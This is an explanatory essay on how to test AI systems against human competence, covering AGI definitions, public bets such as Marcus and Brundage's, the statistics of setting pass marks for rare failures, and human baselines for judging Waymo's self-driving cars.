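# Testing AI against human competence in driving, large-scale coding and surgery

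## What tests for human-level AI have asked for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most kinds of task. Writers disagree about which tasks count and which humans to compare with. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who helped coin the term, said in 2023 that he meant a system better than a typical person at virtually every cognitive task people can do. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, replied that this lowered the standard. He had earlier defined AGI as intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond)" that of humans. A machine that beats untrained people most of the time could still fail to meet that definition.

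The opposite of AGI is a task-specific system. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming, as Adams, Arel and colleagues observe in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). A test for AGI has to distinguish between the two kinds of system, and the usual tests have often failed to do so. Some critics therefore propose judging progress by whether AI can do work that people already do to a known standard, such as driving as safely as a human, writing large software that works reliably, or operating on a patient without a surgeon's help. The general idea goes back at least to 2005. Driving and coding became part of it at different times, while surgery has rarely been included.

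### Benchmarks, proxies and saturation

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are published sets of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Many benchmarks are proxies, meaning that they replace a hard question with one that is easier to mark, as chess once stood in for reasoning. A machine can then score highly without having the ability that researchers want to measure.

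In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues, pioneers of AI, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still took grandmaster-level play as a sign that machine ultra-intelligence was near. Both remarks appear in *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Newell's group also allowed that some trick might play excellent chess without teaching anyone about human thought, much as a wheel does a leg's job without resembling one. Mechanical search, with rules of thumb for scoring positions, turned out to be such a trick.

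In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text and tries to work out whether the other party is a person or a machine. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026) recalls in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, rewarded programs for simulating human typing errors. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) similarly objects that in practice the test often reveals how easy people are to fool.

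Exams have a related weakness. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 could pass the bar exam by drawing on a huge store of memorised training material, though it lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, warns in a chapter for the OECD that examiners designed such tests to distinguish between humans, so the results can mislead when the candidate is a machine. Examiners of humans have no reason to check for abilities that every human candidate has. Test answers may also have leaked into the training data. Marcus argues that outsiders can conclude almost nothing from a high score unless they know what a company put in that data.

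Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. This can happen sooner than careful forecasters expect. In April 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet at even odds that no more than one of seven AI milestones would be met by the start of 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett later called the MMLU milestone a poor choice, since random guessing earns 25% and even 80% would not indicate much competence. In the original discussion, he had remarked that whenever AI excels at one benchmark, somebody usually invents a slightly harder one.

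Newman proposed testing AI on real tasks instead of stand-ins for them. He noticed that AI had often beaten expectations on artificial problems but had consistently lagged behind them on self-driving cars, and he did not think this was a coincidence. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, an earlier post on Am I Stronger Yet?, he had already replaced the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether it can "hold down a job".

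### The employment test and the cup of coffee

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, had proposed much the same thing in a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the passage along with Nilsson's sample of 22 job titles, which range from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied that humans do all of them, so "human-level" AI must be able to do them too. Adams and colleagues quote him arguing for "general-purpose, educable systems"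 that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a special-purpose machine for each one.

Later in the article, Nilsson relaxed the condition so that machines would only need to be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers gave them the work, partly because many present jobs would disappear, as buggy-whip manufacturing had. MIRI suggested testing this by agreeing on a list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having the machine take them all. MIRI acknowledged that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass every exam.

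The coffee test is based on a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In an interview that *PC World* published on 19 July 2007, he said that nobody would ever build a robot able to "walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee". At an October 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, held to draft a roadmap towards AGI, one participant turned this remark into a test procedure, which Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives in full. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. It must knock or ring, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

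Later proposals often lack two features of that text, a human baseline and a discussion of how an engineer might cheat. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old who had spent about a week learning and practising in various homes could manage in the vast majority of houses. The proposer also thought that only a machine able to learn household chores in general would be worth building for the task, because building a coffee maker into the robot would be far cheaper than hand-coding every skill.

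### Marcus's five tasks and the bet with Brundage

On 31 May 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet. Marcus had worked out the terms with Davis and ordered them from what most people find easy to what demands expertise. By his prediction, AI in 2029 would still be unable to do the following:

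1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer the same sort of question, going beyond the literal text.
3. Work as "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", an extension of Wozniak's coffee.
4. "Reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or from conversation with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries does not count.
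5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that permits formal verification.

Musk would win the bet if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage them, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". Other backers raised the stake to $500,000 within days of the offer (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Musk had not replied by 7 June 2022.

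Marcus did find an opponent later. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten tasks and a deadline at the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage kept four of the five tasks from 2022 and dropped the kitchen, since neither wanted the result to hinge on robotics. The six others ask an AI to:

- write brief biographies and obituaries without invented facts
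- master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries

Brundage was confident enough to give Marcus ten-to-one odds in their bet. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

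Ten wholly separate systems would not satisfy the bet, but some tailoring to each task is acceptable if it takes modest resources. The suggested figures are a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges with broad discretion decides the outcome. The judges are to ask whether a task is technically feasible, so AI does not fail one merely because no company has attempted it. The two men have since clarified that obituaries must match those of the *New York Times* in length and quality. They also softened the proof task after a mathematician, Daniel Litt, raised concerns about it. It originally covered arbitrary proofs, but now covers only those that rely on results in existing formal libraries or results available from a limited amount of further reading. Succeeding on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics would count as a pass. The bet's page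 carried no ruling as of March 2026, and as of October 2026 the deadline is almost fifteen months away.

### Proposals without a fixed list

Other writers have proposed tests that don't list tasks. In 2023, before Marcus and Brundage made their bet, Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed one in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. He would give an AI $100,000 to invest and a few months to make a million dollars on a retail web platform, and let it choose the method.

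Ng published his "Turing-AGI Test" at the start of 2026. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject, who might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work "as well as a skilled human". The judge does not reveal the tasks beforehand, so developers cannot tune a system to them as they can, at least indirectly, with a published benchmark. Ng modelled the test on remote work, so it cannot cover driving or surgery.

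Other lists from 2026 are more like forecasts or experiments than definitions of AGI. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks how ten predictions about games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics stood on 13 August. Two AI models did much of the scoring. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes trials in which AI managers run a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

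### Newman's four requirements

Newman set out four requirements for a good test, which he calls a milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate, indicate real impact on the economy and society, and measure the thing of interest directly instead of through a proxy. It should also rule out degenerate solutions, which technically pass the test through a fluke or a loose definition. His example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. It was arguably the first book by a machine, and people took an interest in it only because a machine had written it.

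Few of the proposals meet all four criteria. Following the plot of a film is easy to describe but has little economic importance. "Pulitzer-calibre" has no agreed threshold, which is presumably why Marcus and Brundage needed to give judges so much discretion. Ng's test avoids proxies but is less clear, because two judges could set assignments of very different difficulty.

Newman argues that tests based on real work are "self-polluting". One such test might measure the share of open requests for fixes and improvements that AI can resolve in public software projects. LangChain, a popular tool for building AI applications, had 1,654 such requests when he wrote. As soon as AI can handle the easier requests, somebody will use it to clear them, leaving only those it cannot handle. The measured share therefore stays near zero however good the systems become. Freezing a set of requests would stop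 this drift, but the human maintainers who judge the fixes cannot be held constant, and the solutions may leak into later training data. An adviser, David Glazer, suggested counting the share of *closed* requests that AI had resolved without human help. That would be a delayed and noisy indicator of what AI tools achieve collectively, and would not measure the ability of any one new system.

Job descriptions also shift towards whatever machines still cannot do. Newman counted only two of his milestones as meeting every requirement: doing the laundry in a stranger's house and acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. It is odd that the Putnam qualified, since a written competition is the sort of constrained exercise he had warned against.

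The complaint applies to some kinds of work more than others. It is a serious problem for coding tests, because programmers give the easy tasks to AI and keep the hard ones. City streets don't become harder to drive, or diseased gallbladders harder to operate on, when a machine learns to handle them, although a company may still choose which streets or patients to take on.

### How driving, coding and surgery came in

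The Foresight account of the 2009 workshop contrasts AGI with work on well-specified skills, such as driving a car, that engineers could soon build with enough talent and money. In 2013, MIRI mentioned the exams for a US commercial driver's licence as a possible part of an employment test. But the same post warned that a scientist of the 1960s might well have mistaken a self-driving car for AGI, whereas Google had built one using what the post calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in advance.

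The 2022 bet by Barnett and Besiroglu was the first of these proposals to set a numerical standard for driving. It listed seven milestones, all of which they regarded as trivial for a system at the level of AGI. The driving milestone required Tesla's self-driving software to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, across the full range of weather and roads that people normally drive in. A major mistake was one that a human had to correct because the car would otherwise have crashed, grossly broken a traffic law, endangered life or failed to reach its destination. They gave no human error rate for comparison. Their concessions in 2023 don't show whether the driving milestone was met, because any two of the seven were enough to lose the bet.

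Marcus has repeatedly cited driving but never put it on a list. Wadhwa and Marcus named "human-level driving" among the everyday tasks at which AI still failed, and in 2023 Marcus told Legg that machines were not close to matching typical humans at handling unusual circumstances on the road. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, codinghorror describes a separate wager on whether passengers in major cities will be able to use cars that drive themselves in all conditions by 1 January 2030. The programmer John Carmack bets that they will. Neither side presents the bet as a test of general intelligence.

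Coding has the tests that are easiest to trace from one proposal to the next. Nilsson included "computer programmer" on his 2005 sample list but didn't specify what the programmer should produce. In 2022, Marcus and Davis set a size and a standard of correctness by asking for 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Newman preferred a sliding scale based on the longest project, in hours of a skilled programmer's time, that an AI can complete independently. He excluded jobs that are long only because they repeat a small task, such as correcting every spelling mistake in a large codebase. He also warned that the human baseline would be expensive to measure. Timing a person on a one-month project takes a month of that person's work and yields a single data point.

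It is unclear who first proposed surgery as a test of AGI. Surgery is missing from Nilsson's sample, from both of Marcus's lists and from Newman's milestones. Its earliest clear appearance in related work is in a forecasting survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which asked machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 when machines would be able to do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. The 352 respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming truck drivers by 2027 and surgeons by 2053. They agreed much less about surgeons, for whom median estimates ranged from 31 to 46 years across respondents from Asia, North America and Europe, compared with about 10 to 13 years for truck drivers. The survey asked about the whole occupation, so it offers no pass mark for a single operation.

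## How to write a test: the task, the human standard, the help allowed and the pass mark

Anyone turning an occupation such as surgery into a test must first decide what the machine has to do and under what conditions, which people it has to match, how much help it may have, and how often it may fail. Each choice can change whether the machine passes. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a dispensing machine can fill prescriptions as well as its pharmacists do.

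### The task and its conditions

A hospital testing an AI system on filling prescriptions has to write down what the task includes. It could mean only counting out tablets from a clean electronic order, or it could also include reading a doctor's handwriting, noticing that two drugs interact and telephoning the ward. The hospital also has to write down where the test cases come from. A random sample of all the prescriptions that arrive in an ordinary month is harder to dispute than a set chosen by the manufacturer.

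Newman's laundry test on Second Thoughts sets a clear rule without requiring an artificial setting. The house must be somebody's actual home that neither the robot nor its developers have seen before, and the robot must succeed consistently in several such houses.

Realistic work is usually harder to mark than exam questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that builds AI benchmarks, suggests using the ways people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for human contestants. This provides both a marking scheme and a human comparison. Davis's worry about exams still applies, however, because judges who are used to people may not check for mistakes that no person would make.

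### Which human sets the standard

The test could compare the machine with an average pharmacist, a competent one or the best in the hospital. If the machine beats the average, the hospital can expect fewer errors from it than from a pharmacist picked at random. If it matches a competent pharmacist, it meets the standard the hospital applies when hiring. Only a comparison with experts can test a claim that it exceeds human ability. Legg and Marcus were partly disagreeing about which standard to use when they argued over the "typical person".

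Even "average" is ambiguous. Suppose that nine of ten pharmacists make 2 errors per 1,000 prescriptions and the tenth makes 32. The mean is 5. A machine that makes 4 errors per 1,000 does better than the mean, but it makes twice as many errors as each of nine of the ten people it might replace.

Testers then have to measure how well the chosen group performs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, says developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also report any important differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

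The figure for human performance is sometimes a guess. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that his estimates of how long people would need for his coding tasks were not based on data. A headline about "weeks of human work" could easily leave out that caveat.

### Help before, during and after

Engineers can tune the machine to the job before a test, and the test can cap the cost of doing so, as Marcus and Brundage's bet does. During the test, a sensible starting point is to allow the machine the help a human worker would get. Newman, for example, allows a laundry robot about as much support as a house-sitter would get, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are and any quirks of the equipment.

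A person may edit the AI's work after it finishes. Newman barred human editors from another of his tests, writing a good novel, because their involvement would make it unclear what the AI had contributed. Most human authors do get help, and he suggested testing an AI author and an AI editor together.

The hospital's test is harder to score when a pharmacist stands beside the machine and can press a stop button. If she catches a wrong drug before it reaches the patient, that counts as a failure for the machine working alone but not for the machine and pharmacist as a team. A fair test compares the team with whatever double-checking the hospital already does. The pharmacist will also sometimes press stop when nothing is wrong, so somebody has to review each stop and judge what would have happened without it.

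### The pass mark

A single error rate would give a short count of vitamin tablets the same weight as a fatal overdose. The hospital needs a separate limit for each level of severity, expressed per prescription, per patient or per year. The acceptable error rate also depends on the test's purpose. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports the length of task that an AI can complete 50% or 80% of the time. These figures help track progress, but no hospital would accept either success rate from a dispenser.

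A pass mark also needs a method for finding failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, raises two questions about any report of zero harmful events: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they study, for how long? A hospital will count a dispensing error that makes a patient ill a week later only if it follows its patients for at least that long.

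### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the machine fills *n* prescriptions without a serious error. Let *p* be its true chance of a serious error on each one, and assume that the trials are independent and that *p* stays the same throughout. The chance of getting one prescription right is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting all of them right is (1 − *p*)^n. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies:

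(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the results. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the Cologne surgeons Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples above 30. They were reminding fellow surgeons who claimed complication-free records that an event missing from a series can still happen. For smaller samples, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*.

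To show that serious errors occur on fewer than 1 prescription in 100, the machine needs about 300 trials with no serious errors (299 by the exact formula). For 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. The same arithmetic applies to the miles needed to judge a self-driving car's death rate and the operations needed to judge a surgical robot's rate of rare injuries.

One failure changes the bound considerably. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report, tabulates reliability limits for various numbers of successes. The 500-trial column below follows from its table, and the other two columns use the same method for the example.

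| Serious errors observed | 95% upper bound after 300 trials | 95% upper bound after 500 trials | Trials needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.60% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 0.95% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 1.25% | 628 |

The hospital must choose the number of trials and the number of errors allowed before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials with no errors allowed, sees one error and decides to continue to 473 trials with one error allowed. A machine whose true error rate is exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

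A zero-failure rule also fails many good machines. A machine with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would complete 300 trials without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one time in four. A longer test that allows a few errors separates good machines from bad ones more reliably, but it costs more to run.

Sometimes the human or existing standard is already well known. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a hypothetical new dye for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its rate of serious reactions. The old dye's known rate is 0.15%, so the new one could still be twelve times worse. Bringing the bound down to the old rate would take about 2,000 patients with no serious reactions.

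Winkler and colleagues think it is a mistake to rely on the bound alone. They prefer a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, meaning a stated belief about the rate before the trial. If the analyst expects the new dye to resemble the old one and thinks there is a 95% chance that its rate is below 0.75%, the data from the same 167 patients lower the 95% limit to 0.11%. This makes good use of what is already known about dyes, but it helps less with a new kind of AI. A manufacturer and a sceptic would start from very different priors, and with no failures in the data, the choice of prior can largely determine the answer. The rule of three doesn't require a prior, so both would calculate the same limit.

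### Comparing two uncertain rates

The human rate usually comes from a sample too, so it is also uncertain. Suppose the pharmacists made 2 serious errors in 200 prescriptions, or 1%, and the machine made none in 300. The machine's upper bound of 0.99% is just under the pharmacists' 1%, but that doesn't show the machine is better. The 95% interval for the pharmacists runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so their true rate could be far below the machine's upper bound. If both were equally reliable, the two errors would both fall among the pharmacists' prescriptions about 16% of the time by chance (200/500 × 199/499).

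Dividing one error rate by the other doesn't help, because zero errors would make the machine look infinitely safer. Some analysts get round this by adding one to each of the four counts, which are the errors and successes for the machine and for humans. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* warns that this adds four imaginary cases, so in a small study the interval is too narrow.

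The pass mark depends on the claim. Superiority means that the machine's error rate is lower than the human rate, so the whole confidence interval for the difference (machine minus human) must lie below zero. Non-inferiority means that the machine's error rate exceeds the human rate by less than a margin fixed in advance, if at all, so the whole interval must lie below that margin.

Suppose the hospital sets a margin of 0.2 percentage points. An interval from −0.3 to +0.1 establishes non-inferiority but not superiority. An interval from −0.5 to +0.6 establishes neither. People often report such a result as "no significant difference" and wrongly conclude that the machine is as good as a human. A small trial tends to produce a wide interval however bad the machine is.

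A very large trial can lead to the opposite mistake. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, points out that a big enough sample can reveal a statistically significant difference between two values that are the same for practical purposes. The interval shows the size of the difference, which a verdict of "significant" does not.

The margin deserves as much scrutiny as the result. If pharmacists err 1% of the time, a machine with almost six times their error rate could pass under a margin of five percentage points. A tight margin, however, needs many trials. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if the true failure rate is 1%, it takes 29,799 observations to bring the expected 95% upper limit down to 1.10%, and 113,244 to bring it down to 1.05%. These figures are for estimating a single rate and don't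 account for uncertainty in the human rate.

### Averages, repeats and updates

The overall error rate can fall while the worst outcomes become more common. Suppose that in 10,000 prescriptions the pharmacists make 100 errors, one of them fatal, and the machine makes 50, five of them fatal.

A good average can also hide a group with hardly any evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If only 60 of the machine's 300 clean prescriptions were for children, the upper bound for children is about 5%, compared with 1% for all 300.

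The derivation assumed independent trials, but repeats may not be independent. If the machine always responds to the same order in the same way, filling 30 different orders ten times each gives 30 informative trials, not 300. The upper bound is then close to 10%.

It also assumed one unchanging machine. Suppose the manufacturer updates the software after 200 clean prescriptions and the new version fills another 100 without error. The bound for the new version is about 3%, because only the last 100 trials tested it. If the update was tiny, it is reasonable to give the old record some weight, but doing so relies on a prior belief that the two versions behave alike, and updates sometimes break things that used to work. The case for pooling the trials is weakest when the manufacturer made the update in response to a failure and wants to leave that failure out of the count.

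### How a test goes wrong

A manufacturer can satisfy all of this arithmetic and still produce a misleading result, most simply by choosing easy cases. Suppose one prescription in ten is difficult in ordinary work, and the machine errs on 0.1% of routine prescriptions and 5% of difficult ones. Its overall error rate is then about 0.6%. If only one in a hundred of the manufacturer's test cases is difficult, the measured error rate falls to about 0.15% with no change to the machine. The comparison is even more misleading if the pharmacists' figure comes from ordinary work, or from a ward where they handle the prescriptions the machine rejects.

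Undisclosed help has a similar effect. The machine might send 40 of 1,000 prescriptions to a person in another building, and the manufacturer might count that person's answers as the machine's. If those were the 40 the machine was most likely to get wrong, the published rate would measure the combined performance of the machine and the person. A weak human baseline can mislead even when nothing is hidden. The manufacturer could test newly qualified staff at the end of a night shift, without the reference software they normally use, and truthfully report that the machine outperformed qualified pharmacists.

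Uncounted retries can make a poor machine look excellent. A system that succeeds 60% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A manufacturer that reports only the best of five attempts can therefore claim a 99% success rate, although a patient gets only one attempt. Retries across companies are harder to see, because the public will hear only about a machine that passes. If twenty firms each submit a machine with a true error rate of 1% to the 299-trial test, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

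The main defence against a misleading result is to publish the rules before the trial and account for every attempt afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers recommendations for evaluating AI, including registering the protocol in advance. A registered protocol would fix the source of the cases, the human comparison group, the permitted help, the number of trials and the margin before anyone knew which choices favoured the machine. It would not expose a helper the manufacturer hid, so an independent reviewer also needs access to the logs.

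Developers' reporting has fallen short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 reports on three leading AI models with the STREAM standard and found noticeable gaps. Example test questions and detailed accounts of the conditions under which developers elicited the models' answers were among the weaker areas across the industry.

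## Driving: choosing the human driver to compare with

A company that calls its cars safer than a human driver could mean any of three drivers. One is the average driver, whose crash record includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Another is a computer model of a sober driver who always watches the road. The third is the "careful and competent" driver described in some laws and technical standards. A car can be safer than the average driver but less safe than the other two.

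### Three standards

The average driver is the easiest to measure, because governments already collect crash reports and estimate how far people drive. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars with the average driver in its published safety record. Waymo says this comparison shows how its cars change current road safety, and researchers assessed electronic stability control in the same way. Waymo uses other evidence to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release.

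A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard, since it excludes drunk and reckless drivers. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. British law already defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, but neither that definition nor the Act gives a crash rate for such a driver.

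Engineers need something more exact. ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving, offers them two options, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. They can set a limit on how often the car behaves dangerously, or require it to prevent any accident that a model of "a competent and careful human driver" would prevent. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes than average could meet the first requirement but fail the second if one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided.

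United Nations rules for automated lane keeping on motorways also use a modelled driver, whose response time is fixed. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues object in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that people's response times depend on the situation, and that it is often unclear when to start measuring them. Their alternative is Waymo's own model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). A conflict is a situation in which somebody must act urgently to avoid a crash. Waymo's researchers fitted the model to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. The modelled driver responds faster when a hazard becomes obvious more suddenly.

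NIEON is the strictest of the three standards for reacting to an emergency. No real driver matches it, because everyone looks away from the road at times. The simulation also tests braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps the best result, while a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

The NIEON comparison starts only when a conflict does, so it is not the strictest test of driving as a whole. The modelled driver takes over at the speed the Waymo car was already travelling, so any earlier mistake by the car affects both. A car that habitually followed too closely could match NIEON in every emergency and still get into far more emergencies than a careful person would. The careful and competent standard also covers decisions made before a conflict, such as following distance.

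### How Waymo's car compared with NIEON

Scanlon and colleagues tested both on reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's sudden mistake, first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON. They left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the 16 remaining conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes (75%) and NIEON prevented 10 (62.5%). Waymo's software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and reduced it more than NIEON did in all 16 conflicts.

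A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. The 84% also exaggerates how much better an attentive driver is than an ordinary one, because the sample includes only fatal crashes and leaves out the conflicts in which ordinary drivers braked in time.

Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark before it starts driverless service in a new area. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, about half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists, and sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software passed the test, which required it to have no more collisions than NIEON in any group, and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury. Good results with cars therefore could not make up for bad ones with pedestrians.

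The researchers did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on real roads, so the result does not predict a crash rate. They also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over, found that 106 (25%) were of kinds the collection did not yet cover, and added more scenarios.

An outsider might also object that Waymo chose the scenarios, built the simulator and decided how quickly NIEON responds. Adjusting the response time is roughly like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. Waymo sets a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, and says it makes both stricter over time. To check the simulator, Kusano and colleagues repeat about 70 scenarios on a test track before each launch and require the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track does. This is a reasonable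 check on the simulator, but it doesn't test whether the response time is strict enough.

### Building an average driver from crash records

There is no published crash rate for the average driver in a form that suits comparison with a robotaxi (a driverless taxi), so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) calculated one from public records for 2022 in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They measured it in incidents per million miles, which is the number of vehicles in crashes of a given severity per million miles driven.

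The researcher first chooses which crashes to count. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, makes robotaxi companies report any contact that damages property or hurts somebody. The thresholds for police records of human crashes are higher, at $1,000 of damage in California and $300 in Arizona, while Pennsylvania counts only crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow. Comparing every contact a robotaxi company reports with only the human crashes in police records would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

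It is very hard to estimate how often people have minor crashes. Scanlon and colleagues applied two published corrections to the national police data and got 8.9 and 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles. A separate study, mostly of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, found 64.9 crashes per million miles. These estimates are so far apart that almost any robotaxi could look better or worse than human drivers, depending on which one is used.

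Serious crashes give a more reliable comparison, but they are rare, so the fleet has to drive much further. The table uses national crash rates for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It shows how far the fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the robotaxi's true crash rate is half the human rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Robotaxi miles needed |
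|---|---|---|
| Any injury, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.76 | 15 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.11 | 240 million |
| Death | 0.018 | 1,450 million |

Some crash outcomes mean different things for robotaxis and human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues advise against counting crashes that led to a tow, because a robotaxi may be towed for a damaged sensor after a bump that a person would drive away from. Injuries depend on how many people are in the car, and a robotaxi between passengers is empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lists both towing and occupancy among the pitfalls in the data. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Its rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys is 82% below the human baseline. The reduction for injuries is the same, so empty cars probably explain little of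 it.

The next step is to match the vehicles and roads. Waymo's published comparison covers passenger cars on ordinary streets, so the baseline has to leave out heavy trucks, motorcycles and freeways. Nationally, police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 3.29 vehicles per million miles for all traffic, 3.43 for passenger vehicles, and 4.10 for passenger vehicles off the freeways. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would set too hard a standard for a city robotaxi. A fleet that starts using freeways needs a separate baseline for them, which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues provide in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

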